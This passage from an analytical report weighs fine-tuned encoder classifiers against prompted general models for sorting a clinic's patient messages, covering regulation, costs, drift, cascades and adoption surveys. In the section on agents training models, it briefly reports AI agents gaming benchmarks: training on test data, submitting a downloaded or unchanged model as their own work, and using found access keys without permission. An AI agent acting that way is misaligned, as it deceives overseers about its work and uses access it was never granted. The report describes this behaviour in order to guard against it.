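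This is harder with a hosted general model. The sorter's maker could plan to move to a newer version after testing it, but the FDA wants planned changes to be specific, and the maker could say little about what the provider had changed. Under OpenAI's terms, its services aren't meant for diagnosis or treatment, so a maker using them would also have to argue that its product is safe without relying on OpenAI.

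European medical device rules also depend on the software's intended purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an independent body. If it uses AI and needs such an assessment, the EU AI Act classes it as high-risk. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, though it isn't clear that this covers a clinic's ordinary inbox. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document its data, keep logs and arrange for human oversight.

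These duties are the same for models of any size. Under the Act, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so a clinic could take on all these duties by writing a prompt.

Since August 2025, separate rules in the Act have required companies that make general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. The documentation could fill a few gaps in the clinic's safety case, but it wouldn't show that the model sorts patient messages safely.

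The clinic's encoder almost certainly falls outside those rules. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines focus on models that generate content such as text or images and took a very large amount of computation to train. Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally takes on its maker's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation. Fine-tuning on 20,000 messages would use a tiny fraction of that.

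The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed that most of the Act's high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices. A European clinic or its supplier should check which dates and duties are in force before choosing a design. The existing medical device rules apply in the meantime.

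## Counting the costs of building, running and maintaining it

The clinic can make a safety case for either design, so cost may decide between them. The clinic pays for a general model by the message. Most of an encoder's cost comes from building, checking and retraining it, and that barely grows with the number of messages. The encoder is therefore cheaper only above a certain volume.

### The break-even point

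Let *F* be the yearly fixed cost of the small model, *g* the cost of sending one request to the general model, and *s* the cost of running the small model once. The two designs cost the same when the number of requests in a year is

*N* = *F* / (*g* − *s*)

Valdes Gonzalez calculated *g* by multiplying the tokens in each request by their price. At GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, *g* was $276 per million news articles, the figure given earlier. The most expensive option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with worked examples in the prompt, cost $1,272. For an encoder, *s*, the processing time multiplied by the price of the server, was between $5.73 and $10.44 per million articles.

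These figures leave out training and staff. Suppose the clinic also spends $60,000 a year on upkeep, enough for a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $180,000 a year and 300 hours of nurses' time at $50 an hour. The nurses would spend about 250 hours finding 299 urgent messages for a yearly test and the other 50 on monthly checks.

The slowest encoder costs $265.56 less per million requests than the cheapest prompt, so it breaks even at about 226 million requests a year. The fastest encoder costs $1,265.85 less than the most expensive prompt and breaks even at about 47 million. With one million messages, the clinic would save between $266 and $1,266 a year, less than two days of the engineer's time would cost, so it can't justify a small model on running cost alone. Kaiser Permanente's sorter processed 4.7 million messages in five months. At that rate it would handle about 11 million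 a year, still well short of break-even at these prices.

Even that small saving depends on renting a server by the second, as Valdes Gonzalez did, and the first message after a quiet period may take longer. Keeping a server on all year would cost about $1,670, more than even the most expensive prompt.

Building the model adds a one-off cost. Labelling 20,000 messages at 15 seconds each takes 83 hours, or about $4,200 of nurses' time, and a month of the engineer's time costs $15,000. Spread over three years, this comes to about $6,400 a year and raises the break-even point by roughly a tenth. Computing adds little to the cost. One pass through 120,000 news articles took BERT about ten minutes on an A100 processor, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, took about half as long.

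### Longer prompts, reasoning and changing prices

The break-even point depends heavily on how much text the general model processes. The table applies the same $60,000 to all four tasks that Valdes Gonzalez tested. The token counts are for GPT-4o, first without worked examples and then with them.

| Task | Tokens read per request | Encoders, per million requests | Prompting, per million requests | Break-even, millions of requests a year |
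|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases from film reviews | 73 or 151 | $5–8 | $192–600 | 101–325 |
| News topics | 106 or 357 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 | 47–226 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 181 or 757 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 | 22–133 |
| Whole film reviews | 333 or 611 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 | 28–74 |

The encyclopedia prompt grew so much because it included an example for each of 14 labels. The clinic's prompt may also be long, even though its messages are short. If the definitions, rules and message come to 1,000 tokens, a million messages would cost $2,510 at GPT-4o's prices, and the encoder would break even at 24 million messages a year.

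Reasoning lowers the break-even point further. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for those tokens at the higher output rate. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) reports that OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4. If the model read 1,000 tokens and reasoned for 300 on each message, a million messages would cost about $14,000, and the encoder would break even at 4.3 million messages. For the encoder to break even at the clinic's one million, the model would have to reason for about 1,800 tokens per message. A clinic with that bill would do better to turn the reasoning down or try a cheaper general model first.

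The cost of getting a given result from leading models often falls, even though their price per token can rise. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on programming tasks in Rails, a tool for building websites. Their 63 test runs cost $146 with Claude Fable 5, which solved 57, and $75 with its successor, Fable 5.1, which solved 58. If the clinic's prompting bill also fell by half, the break-even point would roughly double. If GPT-4o's price for the news task fell to a tenth, a million articles would cost $27.60, which is $17 more than with the slowest encoder, and the break-even point would rise to about 3.5 billion requests a year.

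Valdes Gonzalez argues that moderate cuts in token prices are unlikely to overturn the overall conclusion that favours encoders. That is probably right for running costs, but most of the clinic's spending on an encoder would be on people, and cheaper tokens would make that spending harder to recover.

A small language model that writes long answers saves a smaller proportion of the cost than an encoder does. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter medical model that diagnoses difficult cases in five stages. It extracts the facts, looks up research, proposes several diagnoses, weighs the evidence for each and picks one. Each case takes about 24,000 tokens and costs $0.0072, compared with $0.0110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $0.0128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

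The small model is therefore 35% to 44% cheaper than prompting, while the news encoders were at least 96% cheaper. But each case costs much more to process than a short article costs to sort, so the savings would still cover $60,000 of upkeep at 11 to 16 million cases a year. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which makes the medical model. They report that the model got 60% of the cases right with the five stages and 24% without them, so the extra tokens are hard to avoid.

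### What Thomson Reuters spent on its own model

Staff and preparation can cost more than computing in much larger projects too. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, launched a language model called Thomson for use in CoCounsel, its AI assistant for professionals. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, estimate that the final training run for the large version cost under $450,000 for three weeks of computing, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole project. The rest covered staff, experts, suppliers and earlier computing. Most of the total went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse.

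The company had first tried cheaper methods, starting with commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning, which improved results on the tasks it cared about but made the models worse at other things. Lorica (2026) spoke to the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, in *What I learned from companies training their own models*.

A core team of about 30 scientists and engineers then continued training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, on 200 billion tokens of text, including law, regulation and news. They next trained it on specific tasks, including practice with the company's own search tools. The company could also draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, decades of organised content, and tests that showed when improving the model's legal performance had made it worse at other things. Few organisations could assemble all this quickly.

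The table compares the trained model with the model it started from and with Claude Opus 4.8, a leading general model. The scores are percentages from tests the developers ran themselves.

| Area | Thomson-1.0-Large | Qwen3.5-397B, its base model | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, average | 78.4 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Tax, average | 85.1 | 81.9 | 86.3 |
| Following instructions | 91.4 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
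| Mathematics | 94.0 | 94.9 | 98.7 |
| Coding | 39.9 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Thomson's training raised its model's average score on legal tests by five points, level with Opus 4.8. The model's coding score fell to four points below the base model's and more than 17 points below Opus's. That may not matter to a law firm, but it would matter to anyone using the model to write software. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, averaged 78.1 on the same legal tests without Thomson's training. A company that trains its own model therefore risks a newer free model catching up before it has recovered its costs.

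Thomson-1.0-Large is specialised, but it has 397 billion parameters, about 40 times the usual upper limit for a small model, and can still solve mathematics problems and write code. Even the version called Small started from a 35-billion-parameter model. The safety arguments for a five-label classifier therefore don't apply to Thomson-1.0-Large, and its success isn't evidence that a small model can match a leading one.

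Thomson Reuters (2026) first used the model in a feature for reviewing large sets of documents, and still uses other companies' models elsewhere in CoCounsel. Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles about 5% to 10% of the product's inference (running models to produce answers). If each request saved one cent, the company would need four billion requests to recover $40 million. Its next model should cost less because the tools and tests already exist, and the company also values control over the model.

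### Keeping the small model accurate

The clinic's encoder is about a thousand times smaller than Thomson, but upkeep is its main cost too. It needs upkeep because of drift, a change over time in the messages or the correct answers that makes a fixed model less accurate. For example, patients may start asking about a new weight-loss injection, or a new online form may lead them to write three words instead of a paragraph. New medical guidance may also reclassify a symptom from routine to urgent. In that case the messages look the same, so software that only checks for unfamiliar text won't detect the change.

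Daily counts can reveal some of these changes. If the sorter flags 45,000 messages a year as possibly urgent, that is about 123 a day, and with only random variation the count would fall between 90 and 155 on nearly every day. Counts also differ between weekdays and weekends, so the clinic should compare each Monday with earlier Mondays. If the count drops to 70 and stays there, someone should read the messages.

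Nurses also need to check messages that the sorter didn't flag. Reading a random 1,000 each month takes about four hours but seldom turns up a missed urgent message, just as checking a random sample of a teacher model's labels seldom turns up a miss. Even if drift raised the number of missed urgent messages from 50 a year to 500, each monthly sample would have only a 41% chance of including one.

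The nurses should therefore also read messages that scored just below the threshold, messages that mention a medicine missing from the training data, and any that staff moved to the urgent queue by hand. Some random checks are still worthwhile because they can reveal problems nobody thought to look for.

The next step is relabelling. The clinic can add the messages that nurses have just read to the training set, but a change of definition may also make old labels wrong. If the clinic decides that a rash after starting a new medicine is urgent, nurses have to find such messages among the 20,000 training examples and relabel them, or the model would learn from two conflicting rules. Valdes Gonzalez points out that when labels are badly defined or have changed, a larger model is often a poor remedy, and the money is better spent on labelling and monitoring.

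The developer then retrains the model, usually starting from the original base model and using both the old and new examples. Training the current sorter on only the new messages would be quicker, but the sorter might forget some of what it had learned. The clinic should keep the model file, settings and training data for each version so that it can go back if the new one does worse.

The old test result doesn't apply to the new version. A first check is to run both versions on the last 100,000 messages and have nurses read the ones that get different labels. If the versions disagree on 1%, the nurses will have 1,000 messages to read, which takes about four hours in total. This check can reveal new mistakes, but it won't find urgent messages that both versions miss.

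The $60,000 budget includes only one full test a year on newly sampled messages, and a second would add $12,500. The clinic could reuse the same test messages, but if the developer keeps choosing versions by their results on those messages, the scores will overstate how well the model performs. Once the clinic has replaced a test set, it can add the old one to the training data, which provides another 299 urgent examples.

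### The burden of running many models

The clinic may later want other models, perhaps to sort referral letters or match test results to patients. Each one would need its own labels, threshold, checks and tests. If the first model costs $60,000 a year and shared tools reduce the cost of each additional one to $30,000, ten models would cost $330,000 a year. The clinic would also have to keep track of which version of each was running and why. With a general model, it would have ten prompts and one supplier, though it would still need ten sets of tests.

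Some companies have reduced this burden. According to Lorica, Reddit reports that a model it adapted from Amazon's Nova took over moderation work previously divided among several models and missed fewer threats. A developer may also want to move to a better base model. C3 AI, a business software company, has repeated its customisation process across five generations as stronger open models became available. The clinic doesn't have to switch to every new release, because its current encoder will keep running and the encoder's accuracy depends mainly on the messages. Each time it switches, though, it has to choose a new threshold and test again.

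### Keeping a wrapped general model working

A prompted general model needs no retraining, but its prompt can also go out of date as patients and medical guidance change, so the clinic needs the same monthly checks. The clinic also has to switch models whenever the provider retires the one it uses.

According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, at least three months for specialised versions, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or legal reasons. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the August 2025 versions of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on December 11, about 16 months after their release. A clinic that adopted one of them in May 2026 would have had only seven months' use.

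Some models last longer. The first version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for October 2026. OpenAI also scheduled its stored prompts and its Evals testing platform to end on November 30, 2026, so a clinic that relied on them would have to move its prompt and its tests. Keeping both in its own files is safer. Fine-tuning a model on OpenAI's servers doesn't avoid the problem, because OpenAI disables fine-tuned models when it retires their base models. It is also winding down the fine-tuning service. The clinic can keep using an encoder as long as it has the file and a computer that can run it.

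After receiving notice that a model will be retired, the developer should compare the old and new models while both are available, the same way they would compare two versions of the encoder, and adjust the prompt using messages kept for development. They should then check that the new model still returns only the five labels, choose a new threshold if it provides scores, and repeat the full test. That test needs about 22 days of mail, so six months' notice is enough if the clinic starts promptly, but two weeks' notice is not.

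These costs change the break-even calculation. The general model needs roughly the same 300 hours of nurses' time a year, which costs $15,000. Suppose it also needs a month of the engineer's time, half for moving to new versions and half for monitoring and prompt changes, which costs another $15,000. Its upkeep is then $30,000 a year, and the encoder costs $30,000 more. *F* in the formula should be this difference, which cuts the break-even range for the news task to between 24 and 113 million requests a year. The clinic would still be far below that range.

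### Using AI agents to train small models

The difference in upkeep comes entirely from the engineer's time, and AI agents can already do part of the engineer's work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small language model and ten hours with one H100 processor to improve the model's score on a test. The agents had internet access but no starter code, training data or human help. The study used four models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, coding, writing, health advice and function calling (turning a request into an exact command for another program).

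In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to improve Gemma-3-4B's coding. It found a public dataset, removed examples that resembled the test and started training on about 203,000 others. When that training attempt ran out of time, it switched to smaller sets. After nine hours and 20 minutes, Gemma's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. Claude's tokens cost $4.62, and the H100 cost at most about $30.

The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2% across the tests. The same small models averaged 18.1% with no further training and a few worked examples in the prompt, and 51.1% in the versions their makers had trained for general use. The agents did much better on function calling, where answers are easy to check. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But it averaged only 31% on function calling across the four base models,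 and its results varied widely, so a clinic couldn't have relied on a single attempt.

Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.2% on the same benchmark for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol. That agent averaged 94% on function calling, nine points above the makers' own versions. The TrainExplorer system itself scored 39.0% overall. It first chooses possible training methods from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one part of the process at a time so that the effect of each change is clear. In a test on one small model, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning and to 34.2% without the one-at-a-time rule.

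These models write text, but a December study, *AUTOEMBED* (El Assadi, Chung and Shah, 2026), tested a task closer to building an encoder classifier. Four agents trained encoders that turn texts into numbers so that software can compare them. Each run again had ten hours on one H100. The agents raised the score of an encoder not yet trained for this purpose from 38.0 to between 58.2 and 62.8. The best result was within 1.5 points of a published model of the same size, although it was 14 points behind at finding relevant documents. None of the agents meaningfully improved an already strong encoder. The clinic would start with an encoder that hadn't learned its labels, which leaves more room for improvement.

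Agents can also get a good score in the wrong way. In tests by Rank and colleagues, some agents trained on the test data, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. El Assadi and colleagues found that one submitted encoder was identical to the base model, and that prompts had produced two thirds of its apparent gain. A clinic using an agent should keep the final test messages on a computer the agent can't reach, and compare the model the agent submits with the base model. If a provider runs the agent's own model, the clinic also needs permission to share patients' messages with that provider, or it must remove anything that identifies the patients.

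Training was already the quickest part of the engineer's job, so how much agents save depends on whether they can also handle monitoring, comparisons and repairs. If they took over nine tenths of the engineer's work under both designs, upkeep would fall to $19,500 a year for the encoder and $16,500 for the general model, mostly to pay nurses. With that $3,000 difference, the break-even range for the news task would fall to 2.4 to 11 million requests. With a 1,000-token prompt at GPT-5.5's prices and no reasoning, the clinic's million messages would cost about $5,000 a year, so the encoder would save about $2,000 after its extra upkeep. Keeping a server on all year for the encoder would use up most of that saving.

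## Sending difficult cases to a general model

The clinic can combine the small model with a general model in a cascade. The small model scores each message first, and the software accepts its label if its confidence, the highest of the five scores, reaches a threshold. The software sends the remaining messages to the general model, so the clinic can use that model's wider knowledge on difficult messages without paying for it on easy ones.

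### What a cascade gains and costs

Suppose the encoder keeps 90% of the messages and labels 98% of them correctly, while the general model labels 85% of the other 10% correctly. The overall accuracy is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.967

The general model labels only 85% of its messages correctly, but it gets the hardest ones, and the encoder might have done worse on them. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) expresses a cascade's accuracy as *A* + *e* × *Δ*, where *A* is the small model's accuracy alone, *e* is the share of messages it passes on, and *Δ* is how much more accurate the general model is on those messages. If the encoder would have labelled 60% of these messages correctly, its accuracy alone would be 94.2%, and passing them on adds 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5 points. The cascade is more accurate than the general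 model alone only if the encoder is the more accurate of the two on the messages it keeps.

The clinic pays to run the encoder on every message and the general model on one in ten. With a 1,000-token prompt at GPT-5.5's prices and no reasoning, that costs about $510 a year, compared with $5,000 for the general model alone. But the engineer has to maintain both an encoder and a prompt, which by the estimates in the previous section takes about $60,000 of the engineer's time a year, compared with $15,000 for the prompt alone. At this volume, the clinic should build a cascade only if it catches more urgent messages.

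### Setting the threshold

If the encoder's confidence is well calibrated, the developer can calculate the threshold below which a message should go to the general model. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) sets it at one minus the sum of the general model's error rate and the cost of calling it. The clinic's specification treats a mix-up between two routine labels as being as bad as one nurse's check, which takes 15 seconds and costs about 21 cents. A call to the general model costs half a cent, or 0.024 of a check. If the general model's error rate is 15%, the threshold is 1 − (0.15 + 0.024), or about 0.83. The developer should measure that error rate on messages near the threshold, since the general model will do better on easy ones.

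This only works if the encoder is right about 83% of the time when its confidence is 0.83. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a distilled model with 0.6 billion parameters that gave a confidence of 1.0 while failing nearly half the time. A cascade built on that model would send no messages to the general model. Developers can often correct such confidence values by dividing the model's raw scores by a temperature, as in distillation, and using held-out messages to choose the temperature.

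Recalibration can't help much if a model gives right and wrong answers nearly the same confidence. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) asked small general models to judge 2,100 pieces of students' mathematical reasoning and state their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave only three confidence values, all near the maximum, and no confidence threshold for sending cases to the larger model brought the cascade within the chosen margin of the larger model's performance.

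The developer also needs to check the threshold on random messages held back from training. Suppose that at one threshold the encoder keeps 1,800 of 2,000 such messages and mislabels 36 of those it keeps, an accuracy of 98%. If the developer picks this threshold because it is the lowest that reaches 98%, it may have done so by luck, and its accuracy on new messages is about as likely to be below 98% as above. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Li, 2026) tested this method and found that it failed to reach the target accuracy reliably in 147 of 190 evaluations.

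A stricter method called Learn then Test succeeded in all 190. It starts with a high threshold and checks whether the number of errors is low enough to be unlikely if the true accuracy were below the target. If so, it lowers the threshold a little and tests again, stopping at the first failure. With 1,800 kept messages and a target of 98%, it would allow only about 25 errors.

The extra certainty requires sending more cases to the general model. Rafe and Das tested Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer, on sorting requests to a virtual assistant into 150 types. Jev kept 93% of the requests with an ordinary threshold, set on held-out data to target 5% errors, but 53% with Learn then Test.

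Even a carefully chosen threshold can fail when messages differ from those used to set it. Brom and Li set thresholds for Jev on English requests and tested them in 51 other language settings, where the guaranteed 95% accuracy held in only eight. Guarantees based on clean text also failed when messages contained ordinary typing mistakes. The clinic should therefore include messages with many typos in its held-out set.

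### Results with old and current models

*Best of Both Worlds*, a Walmart study by Mathur, Popuri and colleagues posted in October 2026, tested a cascade for sorting survey responses into 16 topics. An encoder trained on 21,000 labelled responses had an F1 score of 96%, and GPT-3.5 scored 83%. A cascade that used GPT-3.5 only for responses on which the encoder's confidence was below 0.5 scored 97.5%, at 4.4% of the inference cost of GPT-3.5 alone.

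GPT-3.5 improved the result even though it was much weaker than the encoder. If each response cost about the same to process, the encoder sent roughly one in 23 to GPT-3.5. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the formula implies that GPT-3.5 was about 34 points more accurate on those responses, where the encoder was often close to guessing.

The 4.4% figure excludes the cost of the human labels, which the researchers estimated at $11,000. Running GPT-3.5 on 10,000 responses cost between about $3 and $44, depending on the prompt and the number of responses per request. Newer models have long since superseded GPT-3.5, and the researchers leave those to future work.

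Rafe and Das tested cascades with current models, choosing each threshold on held-out data. One cascade used this-that-model-1.0, a small model with 1.9 billion parameters, derived from a model trained on the assistant requests. It sent 30% of those requests to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight general model, and the pair matched Gemma's accuracy at 37% of its cost. In a second test, on business decisions such as whether to pay an invoice, the small model sent on 94% of cases, so the cascade saved almost nothing.

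The table adds Burleigh's cascades and one from *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026). Scores are out of 100. They are F1 for the survey responses, agreement with human raters beyond chance for the mathematics, and accuracy for the rest.

| Study and task | Models | Small alone | Larger alone | Cascade | Cost compared with larger alone |
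|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues, survey responses | RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 | 96 | 83 | 97.5 | 4.4% |
| Rafe and Das, assistant requests | this-that-model-1.0, Gemma-4-31B | 86.3 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 37% |
| Rafe and Das, business decisions | this-that-model-1.0, Gemma-4-31B | 59.7 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 97% |
| Ibrahim and Zaki, median of 15 social science tasks | Jev, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.0 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 56% |
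| Burleigh, students' mathematics | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 80.2 | 24% |
| Burleigh, students' mathematics | GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 51% |

Only Walmart's combination beat both of its models. The others at best matched the larger model for less money, and the saving matters little to a clinic whose general model costs $5,000 a year. Rafe and Das also found that an encoder fine-tuned on the assistant's labelled requests was more accurate than any cascade they compared for that job. The clinic would probably gain more from improving its encoder first.

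### Confident mistakes about urgent messages

A cascade with high overall accuracy can still be dangerous. If the encoder keeps 900,000 messages a year and labels 98% of them correctly, it makes 18,000 mistakes, more than three times the number of urgent messages. It could mislabel every urgent message it keeps and still meet a 98% accuracy target.

Suppose the encoder labels 500 urgent requests for inhalers "prescription", each with a score of 0.97. That is above the threshold, so the general model never receives them. Replacing the general model with a perfect one would raise overall accuracy from 96.7% to 98.2%, but the clinic would still miss those 500 urgent messages, ten times its yearly limit.

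A model's high-confidence answers can be reliable on one task and mostly wrong on another. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 on 78% of items in a task about empathy in online support conversations, but 62% of those answers were wrong. On figurative language, 97.5% of its answers at the same confidence were right. A confidence threshold that works for appointments may therefore fail for urgent messages.

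A few confident mistakes can also remove much of the benefit of automation. On the customer messages that Weisser and Lukassen studied, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both had F1 scores of about 0.90. But software could accept only the most confident 59% of Qwen's decisions before accuracy fell below 95%, compared with 94% of Claude's. The researchers measured these shares on the test data itself, so both would probably be lower on new messages.

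Passing a message to the general model doesn't help if it makes the same mistake as the clinic's encoder. *Jev-ToM* (2026) cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch in which errors shared by Jev and larger models limited the gain from a cascade. Shared errors would be especially likely if the clinic had distilled its encoder from the general model that handles the difficult messages.

The clinic can reduce the danger by keeping its separate threshold for urgent scores. An inhaler request that scored 0.97 for prescription and 0.02 for urgent would then still go to a nurse. The developer can also set a stricter confidence threshold for the prescription label than for the others, but each threshold then needs its own held-out messages. Neither measure catches an urgent message that scores 0.001 for urgent, so the clinic still needs random checks.

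### How the general model changes the safety argument

The encoder's five-output layer is the clinic's firmest limit on what the model can do, but in a cascade it covers only the messages the encoder keeps. The other 100,000 a year go to a general model without that limit. These tend to be the messages least like the training examples, and the clinic has the least evidence about how any model will handle them. Someone can also reach the general model deliberately by writing a strange message that lowers the encoder's confidence.

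The safety case therefore has to include the weaker evidence for a wrapped general model. The 299-message test can still support the clinic's claim about missed urgent messages, as long as the clinic runs it on the whole cascade and repeats it when either model changes. Retraining the encoder changes which messages it passes on, so the unchanged general model may make more mistakes.

Some unfamiliar messages never reach the general model. In the assistant test, with a threshold that kept its errors on valid requests to about 5%, Jev still accepted 31% of requests that fit none of the 150 types. Adding an explicit "out of scope" answer reduced this to 19.5%. The clinic therefore still needs its separate checks for messages outside the specification.

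If the clinic does use a general model here, it should give the model no tools and let other software act only on the label the model returns. It should also never let the general model cancel a check that the encoder's urgent score has triggered. The general model could then still misroute a routine message or miss an urgent one that the encoder also missed, but it couldn't stop a nurse from checking a message the encoder had flagged.

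### Passing messages to a nurse

Sending the uncertain messages to a person preserves the limit on the system's capabilities, because the encoder is then the only model in it. It also keeps the messages inside the clinic. Reading 100,000 messages a year at 15 seconds each would take 417 hours and cost about $20,800, compared with $500 for the general model. Difficult messages may take longer, and at a minute each the cost would be about $83,000.

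Many clinics would struggle to find staff to review the difficult messages. Basu and colleagues note that medical assistants or care coordinators usually read patients' messages first, and that practices serving poorer areas often have too few of them. A nurse might not see a message sent at night until morning, while a general model would label it within seconds.

Nurses will make mistakes on these messages too, though they can phone the patient and ask for more information. In Burleigh's study, three human raters judged each piece of work and disagreed on 10% of the pieces. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 where the raters agreed and 0.83 where they didn't, so a cascade tends to send on the cases that people also find hard.

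The clinic can afford human review if nurses read only the messages that might be urgent. The cautious sorter from the earlier comparison flags 45,000 messages a year, which nurses could read in about 188 hours for $9,400. For the rest, the clinic can accept the encoder's label, even a low-confidence one, because under the clinic's specification a mix-up between two routine labels is no worse than one nurse's check.

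## Why companies keep choosing general models

Including upkeep, a general model would cost the clinic about $35,000 a year and an encoder about $60,000. Organisations with far larger budgets and more engineers mostly choose general models too, and cost is only one of their reasons.

### How many companies train their own models

Most of the available figures come from companies with a stake in the results. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, published *State of Agent Engineering*. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey for the investment firm a16z, which discloses that it invests in OpenAI. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents a survey that Amplify, another investment firm, ran with the software companies Notion and Vercel. The interviews in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan,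 Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) come closest to independent research, but some of the researchers work for IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and technology companies including Google and Amazon helped fund the work.

| Survey | Who answered | Fine-tuning | Open or self-run models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 1,340 people, late 2025 | 57% don't fine-tune | A third invest in running their own models |
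| Pan and colleagues | 20 teams with working agents, 2025 | 14 of 20 use models without further training | 3 of 20 use open models |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 executives at very large companies | Large companies have moved away from it | Over a third prefer closed models |
| Yaron | 1,048 people who build with AI, 2026 | Most have no fine-tuning in their systems | 45% use open-weight models, 94% use closed ones |

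Notion reports that 54% of respondents to the Amplify survey use open-weight models, with 37% using them as released and 17% fine-tuning them. More than nine in ten of these open-weight users also use closed models. None of the groups surveyed is a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and nearly half of LangChain's respondents work at companies with fewer than 100 people.

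Companies that sell AI products seem to behave differently. The investment firm ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* reports that many companies in its network send most of their work to smaller or fine-tuned models and only the hardest tasks to leading models. According to SaaStr, ICONIQ's mid-2026 survey of about 305 executives at such companies found that open-source models made up 40% of the application layer. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimates that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. AIgazine reports that Menlo put the open-source share of the language model market at 11%, down from 19%.

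The two shares measure different things, but request volume probably explains part of the gap. A software company runs the same feature for all its customers, so it can spread the cost of training over more requests. Wang and colleagues also found that start-ups often use fine-tuned open models, while large companies rely on prompts and send different tasks to different models.

These surveys probably understate how many small classifiers are in use, because they all concern generative AI and agents. A bank that has filtered spam with a fine-tuned encoder since 2019 may not have mentioned it, and Kaiser Permanente's sorter isn't an agent.

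### What a general model saves the buyer

A manager can try a prompted general model within a day. The clinic would need weeks of labelling and engineering before it could try an encoder. This head start matters less if the clinic tests properly, because both designs need the same large test. But many companies never run such a test. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback and trials with live traffic. Without a test set, a company can't find out whether a trained model would make fewer mistakes, so it has little reason to replace a prototype that seems to work.

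Each further task takes even less work. If a clinic already has a contract and a healthcare addendum with a provider, it only needs to write and test another prompt to sort referral letters. In the a16z survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers where they had the choice, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Many buyers don't choose a model at all. AIgazine reports Menlo's estimate that companies buy 76% of their AI solutions rather than build them. A clinic that buys messaging software with a built-in sorter gets whichever model the vendor picked.

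General models also improve without any training by the customer. Teams told Pan and colleagues that fine-tuning takes a lot of work, which they would have to repeat whenever they moved to a newer base model. Moving a prompt is easier but can still go wrong, and some teams keep old models running because newer ones break their prompts and tests. For example, Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4o, costs less per token but reasons before answering by default, which can raise the bill, slow the replies and break older software.

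People who can train models are scarce. Executives in the a16z survey named limited AI talent as one reason for preferring closed models, along with the pace of improvement and data security. In the Amplify survey, more than half of the people with over ten years' experience in software had worked with AI for three years or less. The teams in Pan's study called running costs negligible compared with the pay of the doctors and senior engineers whose work their agents support, so speed was a better reason to train than cost. Of the four teams with a strict limit on response time, three used fine-tuning.

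Model providers have a reason to encourage prompting, because they earn money each time the clinic sends a message and nothing when it runs an encoder on its own server. Companies in the a16z survey increased their average spending on language models from about $4.5 million to $7 million in two years, and they expected it to reach $11.6 million in 2026. A provider would lose some of that income by telling customers when a free encoder would be enough. Companies that sell chips or training services gain from advising customers to train their own models.

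### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

For almost three years OpenAI offered an option between training a small model and prompting a general one. Customers could upload examples and get a fine-tuned version of an OpenAI model, which ran on OpenAI's machines. The service opened in August 2023 with GPT-3.5. By April 2024, according to OpenAI, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

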